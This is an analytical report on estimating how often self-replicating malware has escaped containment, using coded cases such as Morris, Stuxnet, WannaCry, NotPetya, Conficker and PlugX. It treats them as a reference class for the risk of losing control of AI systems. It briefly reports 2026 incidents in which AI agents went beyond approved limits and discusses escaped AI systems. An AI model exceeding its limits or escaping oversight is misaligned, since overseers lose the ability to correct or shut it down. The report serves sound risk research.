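# Estimating a Base Rate of Uncontainable Releases from the History of Malware

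## What a base rate of uncontainable releases would measure

Computer viruses and worms are programs that copy themselves from one program or machine to another. People have been releasing them since the early 1980s, and some spread too far for anyone to recall them. A base rate of uncontainable releases would measure the share of all such releases that proved impossible to stop. Nobody recorded the history of malware (malicious software) with that question in mind, so estimating the rate requires a series of decisions about what to count, and those decisions are harder than the arithmetic.

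### Viruses, worms and releases

*Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) describes a virus as a segment of machine code, typically 200 to 4,000 bytes long, that copies itself into a larger "host" program. When somebody runs the host, the viral code also runs and spreads the infection. A worm runs without a host and travels from machine to machine across a network.

In practice the distinction is less clear. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, use "worm" for any malicious program that can spread between systems without the attacker breaking into each one separately. This includes the email worms of around 2000, many of which spread only when a user opened an attachment. The label matters little for a base rate, because both kinds are replicators, meaning programs that make working copies of themselves.

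The outer boundary of what counts as a case matters more. Fred Cohen's 1983 definition of a virus, the first formal one, covered any program that could reproduce itself. Spafford points out that this makes compilers and text editors viruses. A count that included every compiler would have an enormous number of cases and almost no disasters, so the rate would be tiny and useless.

The estimate should count releases, not every self-replicating program. A release occurs when a self-replicating program first runs on a machine that its author does not own or has no permission to use, whether or not the author intended it. This definition excludes a fair amount of early work. In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp of the research center Xerox PARC described the first worms, which moved around an experimental local network freeing up file space and delivering mail. Running them was not a release because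 they ran on the laboratory's own machines. The mainframe viruses known by 1994 are also excluded, because all of them were academic experiments in controlled environments. Elk Cloner, a virus that went out on several bulletin board systems in 1981, was a release, and so was the Internet Worm of November 1988, which in Spafford's words "spread out of control" over thousands of machines.

An uncontainable release is one that people could not stop within a stated time despite a serious effort. Without a stated time, a worm that defenders halt after a week would be classified the same as one they halt after fifteen years. The definition requires a serious effort because a virus that kept circulating through neglect might have been containable.

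### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined class of cases, measured as events divided by cases or by time. *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications* (2016), a training course from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives an example. The United States had 130,557 accidental deaths in 2013 and an estimated population of 316,128,180, a rate of about 1 death per 2,421 people per year.

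The reference class is the group that supplies the cases, here everyone living in the United States. Anyone who uses the rate to estimate their own risk is assuming that they resemble the rest of the class in the ways that affect that risk. A roofer probably doesn't. A rate for roofers would fit better, but it would be based on far fewer deaths and so would vary more from year to year.

Nuclear engineers have argued over whether past accidents can be used to estimate future risk. After the Fukushima accidents of 2011, several researchers used the accident record alone to estimate how often reactors fail. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, objected that such estimates treat all the plants in the group as "exchangeable", meaning identical in design and running under the same conditions. But risk depends heavily on the details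 of each plant, and operators make safety improvements after accidents. Siu and colleagues argue that past accidents are evidence of how the group will behave in future only if the plants are exchangeable.

The objection applies at least as strongly to malware. Halstead and Righetti conclude that before 2005 many low-skilled attackers launched worms that infected large numbers of systems, and that such attackers can no longer do so because software vendors improved email filtering and patching. A rate calculated over the whole period averages two quite different situations, but restricting the class to recent years leaves hardly any events. No choice of class is neutral, so an analyst can only state which class the rate comes from and show how much the rate changes with a different one.

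### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

People who ask "how often does malware get out of hand?" may mean any of three things. The release rate is the number of releases per year. The uncontainable share is the fraction of those releases that prove uncontainable. Multiplying the two gives the uncontainable-release rate, the number of uncontainable releases per year. The table uses only illustrative figures to show how these three measures can diverge.

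| Quantity | Unit | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release rate | releases per year | 400 | 1,600 |
| Uncontainable share | a proportion, no unit | 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 |
| Uncontainable-release rate | uncontainable releases per year | 2 | 4 |

Between the two years in this example, defenders halved the chance that a given release would escape containment. The number that escaped still doubled, because people released four times as many replicators. Someone could therefore truthfully report improvement based on the rate per release, or decline based on the number of escapes per year.

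The yearly count alone gives very little information about the danger of a single release. Two uncontainable releases a year could come from 20 releases of which 1 in 10 is uncontainable, or from 20,000 releases of which 1 in 10,000 is.

A web search and a search of research preprints found no published figure for the uncontainable share or the uncontainable-release rate. The closest estimate is from Halstead and Righetti of GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance. They count two data-damaging worms since 2009 that caused at least $1 billion in damage, WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017. Assuming a constant chance from 2009 to 2025, they estimate the probability of such a worm at around 13% a year.

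That is a reasonable answer to a question about economic damage, but the question here is different. The estimate counts attacks per year rather than per release, so a worm that stopped spreading after ten machines has no effect on it. It also selects attacks by their financial damage. WannaCry qualifies even though an accidental kill switch (a built-in condition that shut it down) halted the attack after seven hours. Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected about 10 million systems, would not qualify whatever the start date, because it did not damage data. WannaCry and NotPetya also both used exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) from a single leak in April 2017, and two attacks with a shared cause are weaker evidence of a steady yearly rate than two unrelated ones would be.

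### Why risk analysts want the number

The base rate interests people who are trying to estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system, which means no longer being able to correct, restrain or shut it down. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", and notes that experts disagree about how likely this is. Loss of control can also be milder, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts it by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. An estimate is most needed for the irrecoverable kind, but there is no record of such cases to base one on.

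Between May and September 2026, leading AI developers disclosed a series of events similar to uncontainable releases, in which their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) went beyond approved limits. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examines 22 incident reports and mentions that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI treated the largest case as an early warning of loss of human control. No irrecoverable case has occurred so far, but zero events over a few years, with systems that change every few months, puts only a loose limit on the true rate.

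Insurers estimate accident rates from large statistical databases. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission course, that method needs a body of accidents "which fortunately the commercial nuclear power industry does not have". AI analysts also lack such a body of accidents. One response is to give up on precise figures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, where historical data are scarce or missing.

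Another response is to borrow a reference class from elsewhere. To estimate the effects of superhuman AI over fifty years, Freitas Groff (2023) considered, among other things, the share of species that went extinct after a more capable one arose, including large animals that vanished soon after humans arrived. Freitas Groff weighted the candidate classes partly by intuition, which shows how much the estimate depends on judgment.

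Compared with extinct megafauna, malware seems a fairly close analogue to an escaped AI system. It is software, it copies itself onto strangers' machines, and skilled people have tried hard to stop it. The main reason to doubt the comparison is that the historical programs mostly stayed the same after release. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that an AI system can discover and exploit ways of failing that nobody knew about. Halstead and Righetti exclude from their model worms that can rewrite themselves as an agent would, treating them as a separate threat that needs separate work. If an escaped AI system would behave like one of those worms, the malware record mostly covers an easier containment problem.

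### Initiating events and conditional probabilities

To see where a malware rate could go in such an estimate, it helps to know how probabilistic risk assessment works. This is the method that nuclear engineers use for accidents too rare to count. It starts with an initiating event, a disturbance such as a plant losing its outside power supply, and gives it a frequency: the average number of occurrences per unit of time. Then it follows what could happen next, step by step, in a branching diagram called an event tree. Each branch has a conditional probability, the chance that this step goes wrong given everything that has already happened on that path. Multiplying along the path gives the frequency of the whole accident sequence. In symbols, with λ for the frequency of the initiating event and p₁, p₂ and so on for the conditional probabilities:

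frequency of the sequence = λ × p₁ × p₂ × …

Siu and colleagues use 0.05 per year as an example frequency for loss of outside power. Suppose the emergency generator then fails to start one time in a hundred. Both failures happen together 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years on average. When several sequences lead to the same bad outcome, the analyst adds their frequencies.

Unlike a probability, a frequency can be greater than one. If events occur independently and at a constant average rate λ, the probability of at least one within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt). At 0.1 events per year, the probability of at least one in a single year is about 9.5%, which nearly matches the frequency. At 2 per year, the rate in the earlier column of the table, the probability is about 86%.

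For replicators, the initiating event is a release. If there are 50 releases a year, 10% of them spread widely, and defenders fail to stop 2% of those that spread widely (all three figures are illustrative), the rate of uncontainable releases is 50 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.1 per year. The uncontainable share of all releases is 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.2%. An analyst could easily take that 0.2% from a paper and use it in place of the 2% when calculating the rate. The result would be ten times too low, because the 0.2% already accounts for the releases that don't spread widely.

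Halstead and Righetti similarly multiply, for each class of attacker, the chance that it is able to launch a data-damaging worm by the chance that at least one member would be willing to if able. For individual professional hackers, their median estimate of willingness is 85% a year, but this is conditional on ability, which they think such hackers currently lack.

The release rate of malware has no obvious use in an estimate about AI, because it reflects how often people choose to write and spread viruses. An AI analyst would need a separate frequency for AI systems getting loose. The uncontainable share of releases might carry over, as a rough guide to the probability that people fail to stop something self-copying once it is out. This share is much harder to get from the record than a yearly count of famous outbreaks, since it requires knowing about the releases that came to nothing.

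### The order of work

The analyst first defines the event by deciding which releases count as escapes, meaning that they went beyond the limits their authors intended. The analyst then defines the outcome by deciding when a replicator counts as having been contained or eradicated by people, and by what deadline. Both definitions should be in place before anyone looks at the cases, because with a few dozen well-known outbreaks, an analyst who is free to adjust the wording can reach nearly any answer.

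A base rate also needs a denominator, and choosing one is a problem in AI testing too. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* points out that a loss-of-control rate measured at one fixed limit on an agent's steps is not a hazard per attempt. A high rate might come from an agent that keeps trying or from a boundary that lets too much through, and the rate alone can't distinguish between them.

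The analyst then corrects the record for missing cases, mainly small releases that nobody wrote down, before computing a rate with a range around it. The last step is to apply the rate to AI. Because the rate by then has a defined event, outcome and denominator, anyone who doubts that it applies to AI systems can point to the one that doesn't match.

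## Deciding which releases count as escapes

Most people who wrote viruses and worms released them on purpose. ILOVEYOU, an email worm, reached about 50 million machines in 2000, and according to Halstead and Righetti, its author apparently wanted to prove his skill as a hacker. Nobody had tried to contain it, so its spread was not a containment failure. Counting every outbreak as an escape would treat successful attacks like this one as accidents, but counting only laboratory accidents would leave almost no cases.

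### Four possible definitions

"Escape" could mean any of the following:

- **(a)** The code left a test or a laboratory by accident, before anyone chose to release it.
- **(b)** Someone released the code deliberately, and it went beyond the targets or the speed they intended.
- **(c)** The author could no longer recall the code, whatever they had intended.
- **(d)** Nobody could stop it.

Definition (a) is closest to the everyday sense of "escape" and to the worry that an AI system will get out against its developer's wishes. But evidence is hard to find, because usually only a program's author knows whether its release was an accident, and admitting the accident means admitting to having written the program. Spafford mentions viruses that began as harmless experiments and "got away", but doesn't say which ones. So such cases probably exist, but the public record rarely identifies them.

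Definition (b) covers more cases but needs a more detailed account of intent. Halstead and Righetti distinguish between effects the attacker wanted, effects the attacker only foresaw, and effects the attacker did not foresee. Only unforeseen effects should count under (b). If attackers expect a worm to hit bystanders and release it anyway, its spread to bystanders is within the limits they accepted.

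Definition (c) requires less guessing about motives. A coder can often apply it by checking whether the program had a stop command and whether its author could still send it. But this measures how the program was built, so it doesn't distinguish a vandal who never wanted to recall a virus from a researcher who did.

Definition (d) describes how an outbreak ended, so it belongs with the coding of outcomes. If only unstoppable releases counted as escapes, 100% of escapes would be uncontainable by definition, and the share would be uninformative.

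### The Xerox PARC worm

Of the ten cases below, the one with the best evidence about intent is a program that was never released. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a worm as a computation divided into segments, each running on a different machine. Each segment stored the number of machines the whole worm should occupy. If one segment failed, the others looked for an idle machine and copied the program to it. Xerox PARC had more than 100 Alto computers on its network, many of them idle at night.

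One evening Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. By morning dozens had crashed. Whenever somebody restarted one, the worm loaded itself onto it and the machine crashed again, so the worm remained short of segments and kept searching for more machines. The researchers suspected a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines. They couldn't tell which machines were still running the worm, and some were in locked rooms.

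But they had built in an emergency stop because of what they called an "ill-formed but very real concern". A separate program sent a special packet over the network, and every copy of the worm halted. About 100 dead machines remained around the building.

The Xerox worm meets (b) because it clearly exceeded the limit its creators set. It fails (a) because it never left Xerox's network, and (c) because the stop packet worked. It also does not count as a release, since Xerox owned the machines.

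Later the researchers identified other ways for a worm to outgrow its limit. For example, if a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a network cable and somebody disconnects the middle, each segment loses contact with the other and starts a replacement, so one two-machine worm becomes two. In response, the researchers added checks to the worms and wrote a "worm watcher", a program that could shut down a worm that grew too large. Few malware authors have published such candid accounts, and these two researchers did not have to fear prosecution.

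### Morris, Melissa and what courts establish

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the Internet Worm from a computer at MIT to hide its origin. The release was deliberate, so (a) does not apply. Whether (b) applies depends on whether the worm spread faster than Morris intended. *The Morris Worm* describes the worm as meant to spread "slowly and secretly".

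The code supports that. CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Morri*, a summary of the criminal case, explains that the worm checked whether a machine already had a copy. Morris worried that other programmers would defeat the worm by making their machines always answer yes, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. He also counted on machines being shut down every week or two, which would kill the copies on them.

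The one-in-seven rule could keep the worm slow only if copies rarely queried the same machine, and Morris greatly underestimated how often they would. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that a machine receives one query a day. The rule then adds about one extra copy a week, and the next shutdown removes it. At 100 queries a day, the rule adds about 14 copies a day, and each of those sends out its own queries.

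Morris's actions after the release are stronger evidence of his intent than anything he said later. When he discovered how fast the worm was copying itself, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it. The message arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. Someone who wanted maximum disruption would have had no reason to send it, and Morris did so before the authorities had identified him.

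Morris's conviction provides little evidence about whether he intended the worm to spread as fast as it did. The federal appeals court that upheld the conviction in 1991 ruled that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to access computers without authorization, not that he meant to cause damage. The court therefore did not need to decide whether he was surprised by how fast the worm spread.

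Melissa, an email worm of March 1999, presents the same problem with less evidence to settle it. Its author, David Smith, pleaded guilty and admitted to causing more than $80 million in damage. Halstead and Righetti report that he also claimed the damage was accidental, and they consider it unclear whether that is true. A defendant has an obvious motive to say so. Even if true, the claim wouldn't settle (b), which is about spread, because a person can want a program to travel widely without expecting it to overload mail servers. Melissa mailed itself to the first 50 entries in a victim's address book. Smith may have considered 50 a modest number for a prank, or he may have been trying to reach everybody.

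The motives behind even the biggest outbreaks are often unknown or uncertain. Halstead and Righetti list the apparent aims of 17 major worms from 1999 to 2017, and 11 of the entries are only a question mark or include one. Investigators put far more effort into these worms than into the thousands of small viruses that a full count would have to include.

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

There is even less evidence about releases by governments, which rarely admit to them or stand trial for them. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet worm to damage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. By the time researchers discovered it in 2010, it had reached computers in many countries. By September of that year, analysts at the security company Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected machines, about 60% in Iran.

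Almost none of the machines Stuxnet infected controlled a centrifuge, which suggests an escape. David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported in 2012, from interviews with officials, that the worm's spread beyond Natanz was a mistake. In that account, an error in the code let the worm onto an engineer's computer at Natanz, and the engineer later connected the computer to the internet. But the code also limited how far the worm could spread. A copy on a USB drive would delete itself after infecting three machines, and the worm would stop spreading altogether on June 24, 2012.

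But Symantec traced about 12,000 of the infections to five organizations in Iran. Kaspersky Lab later identified these as companies, several of which worked on industrial control systems. This suggests that the attackers released the worm outside the plant and relied on contractors to carry it in. If so, infecting unrelated office computers was part of the delivery method. The attackers may have foreseen that some copies would spread abroad and accepted this, since the worm's destructive code acted only on equipment set up like that at Natanz.

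The three-machine limit doesn't settle the matter either. It capped how many machines one drive could infect, but each of those machines could infect more drives. Stuxnet's developers either misjudged how far it would spread or were content just to slow it down. Because the evidence is mixed, Stuxnet should be marked "unknown" under (b).

NotPetya is a somewhat clearer case. Western governments attribute it to Russian military intelligence, and Halstead and Righetti describe its aim as damaging Ukraine. The attackers delivered it in June 2017 through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, which would mainly reach firms that pay Ukrainian taxes. About 75% of infections were in Ukraine, leaving around 170,000 in other countries on Halstead and Righetti's estimate of some 670,000 infected systems. Eight companies outside Ukraine and Russia, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, reported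 combined direct costs of $1.8 billion.

Those foreign victims are weak evidence of an accident. Multinational companies had offices in Ukraine that used the same accounting software, so the attackers could easily have foreseen that the worm would spread abroad through internal company networks. The harm to companies in Russia is better evidence. Halstead and Righetti classify it as unforeseen, and name damage to the attacking state as one of the main reasons for states not to release worms. The attackers might have expected some Russian losses and thought them worth it, and no confession or document rules that out. But the choice of a Ukrainian delivery route and the harm to their own side both suggest an accident, so NotPetya gets a tentative "yes" under (b).

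### Whether WannaCry leaked early

WannaCry, the ransomware worm of May 2017, is the only one of the ten that might qualify under (a). An FBI affidavit published by the US Department of Justice in 2018 attributes it to hackers working for North Korea. According to the affidavit, which consists of allegations rather than court findings, two earlier versions appeared between February and April 2017 and spread only within networks for which the attackers already had stolen passwords. On May 9 the security company RiskSense published code for an exploit that had leaked in April. The self-spreading version, which probably contained some of RiskSense's code, struck on May 12.

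Three days is very little time for testing. According to the affidavit, somebody also spent 156 minutes editing the earlier version's ransom note but only four editing the May version's. However, the developers may have been reusing a note they were happy with.

The security researcher Jake Williams made the strongest case for a leak, in Threatpost's *Someone Failed to Contain WannaCry*. Ransomware normally gives each victim a separate Bitcoin address so that the criminals can tell who has paid, but WannaCry used only three addresses. Its kill switch was also crude. The worm shut down if it could reach a certain web address, but its developers hadn't registered the address or required cryptographic proof of who owned it. Williams concluded that WannaCry had jumped from an unpatched test machine to the public internet. He was "100 percent sure" that its developers had never meant to release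 that version. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the attack by registering the address, is more cautious. He said on the podcast Darknet Diaries that the code had many signs of unfinished work and that people still aren't sure whether its developers meant to release it yet.

Other experts looked at much the same flaws and drew quite different conclusions:

- Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, suggested in IBTimes UK's *'Targeted attack gone wrong'* that the attackers had planned something narrower and were unprepared for such a wide outbreak.
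- Symantec, as Fortune (2017) reported, thought that the flaws and the ransom demands suggested hackers who were not pursuing North Korean government objectives.
- The virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev, commenting under Schneier's *NSA Links WannaCry to North Korea* (2017), thought it felt like a private operation and had most likely escaped before it was ready.
- An analysis on CircleID (2017) pointed to careful work elsewhere in the program, such as its handling of encryption keys, and doubted that the campaign was shoddy at all.

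The same bugs can support a leak, a botched targeted attack, a freelance job or a competent operation, so they aren't strong evidence for any of these. Bugs are common in malware that people release on purpose. Spafford remarks that many viruses are faulty, and SirCam, an email worm from 2001, had a routine for filling the victim's hard drive that never worked. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of an accidental leak are 1 to 20 before anyone looks at the code, and that flaws this bad occur in 80% of leaked programs and 40% of deliberate releases. Finding the flaws doubles the odds to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. To be nearly certain of a leak, as Williams was, one would have to believe that criminals almost never release badly broken software.

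The attackers' behavior afterward points, if anything, toward a deliberate release. SecurityWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Creators Make Rookie Mistake* explains that the program was supposed to generate a payment address for each victim, but a timing bug prevented it. According to Symantec, the attackers put out a corrected version soon after the first, which suggested that their main goal was money. They also never used the kill switch, which only required registering a web address, but they had little time to consider it because Hutchins registered the address within about seven hours. The corrected version doesn't rule out a leak either, because criminals whose ransomware got out early might well carry on and collect what they could. By August 2017, about 330 victims had paid a total of more than $140,000.

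WannaCry is therefore "unknown" under (a) and a fairly clear "no" under (b). According to the affidavit, the worm generated random internet addresses, attacked any vulnerable machine it found, and kept changing the range it searched. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) notes that this scanning stopped after 24 hours but resumed when the machine restarted. A program built like that has no intended set of targets to go beyond, which also counts against Recorded Future's idea of a targeted attack.

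### The ten cases coded

The table applies definitions (a) to (c). For (c), "yes" means that at some point while copies were still spreading, the author could not stop most of them.

| Case | (a) Left a test by accident | (b) Exceeded intended targets or speed | (c) Author could not recall it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox PARC worm, about 1980 | No | Yes | No | It took over far more machines than its authors had set, but stayed on Xerox's network and obeyed a stop packet. |
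| Brain, 1986 | No | Unknown | Yes | Two brothers in Lahore put it on floppy disks and later said they wanted to deter illegal copying of their software. |
| Christmas Tree EXEC, 1987 | No | Unknown | Yes | A West German student's script drew a tree and mailed itself to the contacts of whoever ran it. |
| Morris worm, 1988 | No | Yes | Yes | Morris built in a check to slow the copying, and tried to send out instructions for killing the worm. |
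| Melissa, 1999 | No | Unknown | Yes | Smith called the damage accidental after his arrest, and the program had no stop command. |
| Conficker, 2008 | No | No | Unknown | Criminals built it to hijack machines for profit and could send it updates, but outsiders don't know when they lost that ability. |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | No | Unknown | Yes | Officials called its spread an error, infection records suggest a delivery method, and defenders cut off its control servers. |
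| WannaCry, 2017 | Unknown | No | No | Its code was unfinished and attacked random addresses, and registering one web address would halt most copies. |
| NotPetya, 2017 | No | Yes | Yes | The attackers delivered it through Ukrainian software, it harmed Russian companies, and it had no remote stop command. |
| PlugX USB worm, about 2020 | No | Unknown | Yes | Its operators gave up the address of the server that controlled this spying tool, while copies kept spreading on USB drives. |

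Nine cases remain after excluding the PARC worm, which was not a release. Under (a) there are no confirmed escapes and one unknown. Under (b) there are two escapes (Morris and NotPetya), five unknowns and two clear negatives. Under (c) there are seven escapes, one unknown and one negative. The number of escapes therefore ranges from zero to eight, depending on the definition and on how the unknowns turn out.

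WannaCry is a "no" under (c), despite its notoriety, because its authors included a web address that worked as a kill switch, whether or not they meant it as one, and so could have halted most copies at any time. Brain caused much less alarm but is a "yes", because its authors had no way to reach copies on other people's floppy disks.

These ten famous cases were picked because they make the definitions hard to apply, so they can't be used to estimate a base rate. Dividing two escapes by nine releases gives 22%, but that figure only reflects which examples were picked. The list leaves out obscure viruses that infected a dozen machines and died out, which probably make up most releases.

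### A coding rule

An escape, for the purpose of a base rate, should mean a release that satisfies (a) or (b). Those two definitions concern the limits that the author meant to keep. Coders should still record (c), in a separate column, because it shows whether a program had working brakes. Two people who work separately from the same file of evidence can apply the rule as follows:

1. **Check that it is a release.** If the program ran only on machines that its author owned or had permission to use, leave it out.
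2. **Code (a).** Enter "yes" if the author's own account or records from the author's systems show that the code got out before anyone decided to release it. Enter "no" if somebody planted the first copy, admitted releasing it or ran it as a planned operation. Collecting money afterward does not count as evidence of a decision to release. Otherwise enter "unknown".
3. **Code (b).** Enter "yes" only if two different kinds of evidence show a limit and the program exceeded it. The kinds are the program's design or delivery, the author's statements, the author's conduct after release, and harm to the author's own side. Enter "no" if the program sought out strangers' machines without limit, or if the author gained from every extra infection, and nothing suggests that the author wanted a limit. If the evidence is missing, conflicts or comes from a single source, enter "unknown".
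4. **Code (c)** from the program's design and from what happened to any control server, ignoring motive.
5. **Combine.** The release is an escape if (a) or (b) is "yes", and not an escape if both are "no". Everything else is "unknown".

Step 3 treats the absence of a limit as weak evidence that a program's author wanted it to reach strangers. The student who wrote Christmas Tree EXEC set no limit on its spread, but a novice sending greetings may not have worked out what happens when every recipient's contacts get a copy too. A routine that generates random internet addresses is stronger evidence, because it is hard to write one without that aim.

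Under this rule, two of the nine releases are escapes, Conficker is not, and six are unknown. An analyst should keep the unknowns separate and calculate any later figure twice, once counting all of them as escapes and once counting none. Simply recording them as "no" would treat an author's silence as evidence that the release was not an escape.

With so many unknowns, two coders will often agree by chance. Suppose each enters "unknown" for 70% of releases, "yes" for 20% and "no" for 10% (illustrative figures). If they coded at random in those proportions, they would agree 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, subtracts this chance agreement from the actual agreement and divides the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the coders actually agree on 80% of releases, kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57, which is only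 moderate. The analyst should publish kappa along with both coders' original entries, and enter "unknown" wherever the two still disagree after rereading the evidence.

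## Deciding when a release was contained or eradicated

Definition (d), that nobody could stop a release, needs a test for "stopped". Journalists call a worm dead or dismantled when police have seized the server that controls it, it has stopped spreading to new machines, or nobody has heard of it for a while. A rate based on their reports would treat these very different outcomes as the same.

### Dowdle's five levels

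Public health officials had a similar problem with the word "eradication". Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* sets out five levels of success against a disease. Specialists discussed these levels at a workshop in 1997. The last column of the table adapts each level to replicators.

| Level | Meaning for a disease | Dowdle's example | Equivalent for a replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
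| Control | Deliberate efforts bring illness down to a locally acceptable level, and must continue. | Diarrheal diseases | Filters and antivirus software keep infections tolerable. |
| Elimination of disease | An area has no new cases of the illness, but efforts must continue. | Neonatal tetanus | Infected machines remain in a country or network but do no harm, because defenders hold the control server. |
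| Elimination of infection | An area has no new infections, but efforts to prevent a return must continue. | Measles, polio | No new machine in a country or network catches it, and defenders keep blocking it. |
| Eradication | Deliberate efforts permanently end new infections worldwide, and can then stop. | Smallpox | No active infection remains anywhere, and nobody has to guard against a return. |
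| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in laboratories. | None | No copy exists, even in researchers' collections. |

Dowdle's definition of eradication doesn't fit malware exactly because it is based on new infections. With many human diseases, patients recover or die, so existing infections disappear soon after new ones stop. Computers don't recover by themselves, and a neglected machine can carry a worm for ten years, so copies can remain long after the spread stops. Containment therefore requires only that the spread stops, while eradication also requires that no active infection is left.

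Destroying every copy of a piece of malware is nearly impossible. Antivirus companies keep samples to test their products, collectors trade them, and old backups hold forgotten copies. Estimating a base rate doesn't require that every copy be destroyed, because if somebody takes a virus out of an archive and releases it again, that counts as a new release with its own outcome.

The words "deliberate efforts" matter because the base rate is supposed to measure what people can stop, and a virus that died out on its own is poor evidence of that.

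Dowdle also lists what makes a disease a good candidate for eradication: a treatment that interrupts transmission, a practical test for infection, and no place outside humans where the agent can persist. Software defenders usually have the equivalent of a treatment, such as a patch or a removal tool. But they often have no test that reaches every machine, and a worm can survive between outbreaks on USB drives and switched-off computers.

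### Conficker after six years

Conficker is the best-measured case. It appeared in November 2008, just after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited, and a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Every day, infected machines generated a list of 250 web addresses and tried them in search of instructions. The worm's creators needed to register only one of these addresses to reach the machines, so defenders had to register or block them all. An industry coalition, the Conficker Working Group, began doing this in early 2009. It kept most infected machines out of the creators' reach, even though a later version of the worm raised the number of addresses to 50,000 a day. The coalition pointed the addresses it registered to sinkholes, servers that log each connection from an infected machine and send back no instructions.

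Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used those logs to measure how quickly infections disappeared. The criminals had abandoned the worm, so the later decline did not depend on what attackers did next. The data ran from February 2009 to September 2014. For each of 62 countries, the researchers took the average number of internet addresses that called in per hour, divided it by the number of broadband subscribers, and fitted a curve in two parts. Infections first grow toward a ceiling. After the peak they fall by a constant percentage:

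infections at time t = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

Here H is the height of the peak, t_P is the week in which it occurs, and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, so infections fell by 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37%, a year. They fell by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and by over 50% in the fastest.

Conficker infections typically kept rising until around the end of 2010, two years after the patch and well over a year after the coalition had cut off the worm's authors. They kept rising because each copy could infect other machines without instructions. After six years, nearly a million machines still had the worm. At the median rate of decline, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

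Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, ran national centers that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect of these centers on the growth, peak or decline of Conficker infections. A test comparing the rates of decline in countries with and without a center gave a p-value of 0.54, which is no evidence of a difference. Only a handful of countries had centers, so the comparison could have failed to detect a modest benefit. Staff at the German center also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the center opened. But the comparison would probably have detected a large effect, such as a doubling of the speed of clean-up.

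Some of the decline may have come from people replacing infected computers rather than cleaning them, which hardly counts as a success for the defenders. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, which suggests that its victims were slower than average to replace their computers.

Later counts are rougher. According to Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*, the Working Group estimated that more than 600,000 addresses remained infected. Other estimates put infections at about 400,000 in mid-2015 and 500,000 in 2019. If a million infections in late 2014 had shrunk at the median rate, only about 110,000 would have remained by mid-2019. Different counting methods probably explain part of the gap, since the estimates rise after 2015. The decline may also have slowed once the machines that were easiest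 to clean were gone.

### Addresses are not machines

A sinkhole records the internet address of each call, and the number of addresses can differ from the number of machines by a factor of ten or more. Many providers regularly give their customers new addresses. In Germany this typically happened every 24 hours, so one infected laptop might appear as seven infections in a week, while a Dutch subscriber could keep the same address for months. When many machines share an address, the count is too low. Asghari and colleagues left out India because its providers put so many subscribers behind shared addresses.

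The Conficker sinkhole logged 12 million addresses in six weeks at the end of 2014, when about a million machines had the worm. Counting addresses by the hour avoids most of the repeat counting, because few machines change address within an hour, but it misses machines that are switched off and so gives too low a total. Asghari and colleagues accepted the undercount because they wanted to measure rates of decline, which are still correct if the count is always too low by the same proportion.

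### PlugX and removal by remote command

Hackers linked to China have used PlugX since at least 2008, and the version that copies itself onto USB drives has spread around the world. In September 2023, researchers at the French security company Sekoia bought the abandoned IP address of one of its control servers for $7. Aimé and Meslay report in *Unplugging PlugX* that 90,000 to 100,000 IP addresses contacted the server each day, and more than 2.5 million did so over six months.

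Those two figures led to very different descriptions. Aimé and Meslay used the daily count and called PlugX "essentially a small botnet" (a botnet is a network of machines under common control). TechRadar's *Millions of devices still connect to this dangerous malware* used the larger total. The daily figure is the better starting point for a coder estimating how many machines were infected at one time, though it is still only an approximation.

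The worm had a command that made it delete itself, and anyone who held the server's address could send that command. The same response worked for every machine. But it left USB drives infected, so an owner's drive could reinfect a cleaned computer. Sekoia developed a second method that also cleaned any drive plugged in at the time, but it moved and deleted files on other people's property. Neither method could clean an unplugged drive or a computer with no internet connection. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the way PlugX spreads makes it "nearly unstoppable".

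French authorities began removing the PlugX worm in July 2024. After Sekoia called for help, 34 countries requested data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. Of these, 22 expressed interest in active removal and ten carried it out, mostly using the simpler self-delete command. By late December the campaign had sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses. That is almost 11 per address, perhaps because several machines shared an address or because some machines were repeatedly reinfected.

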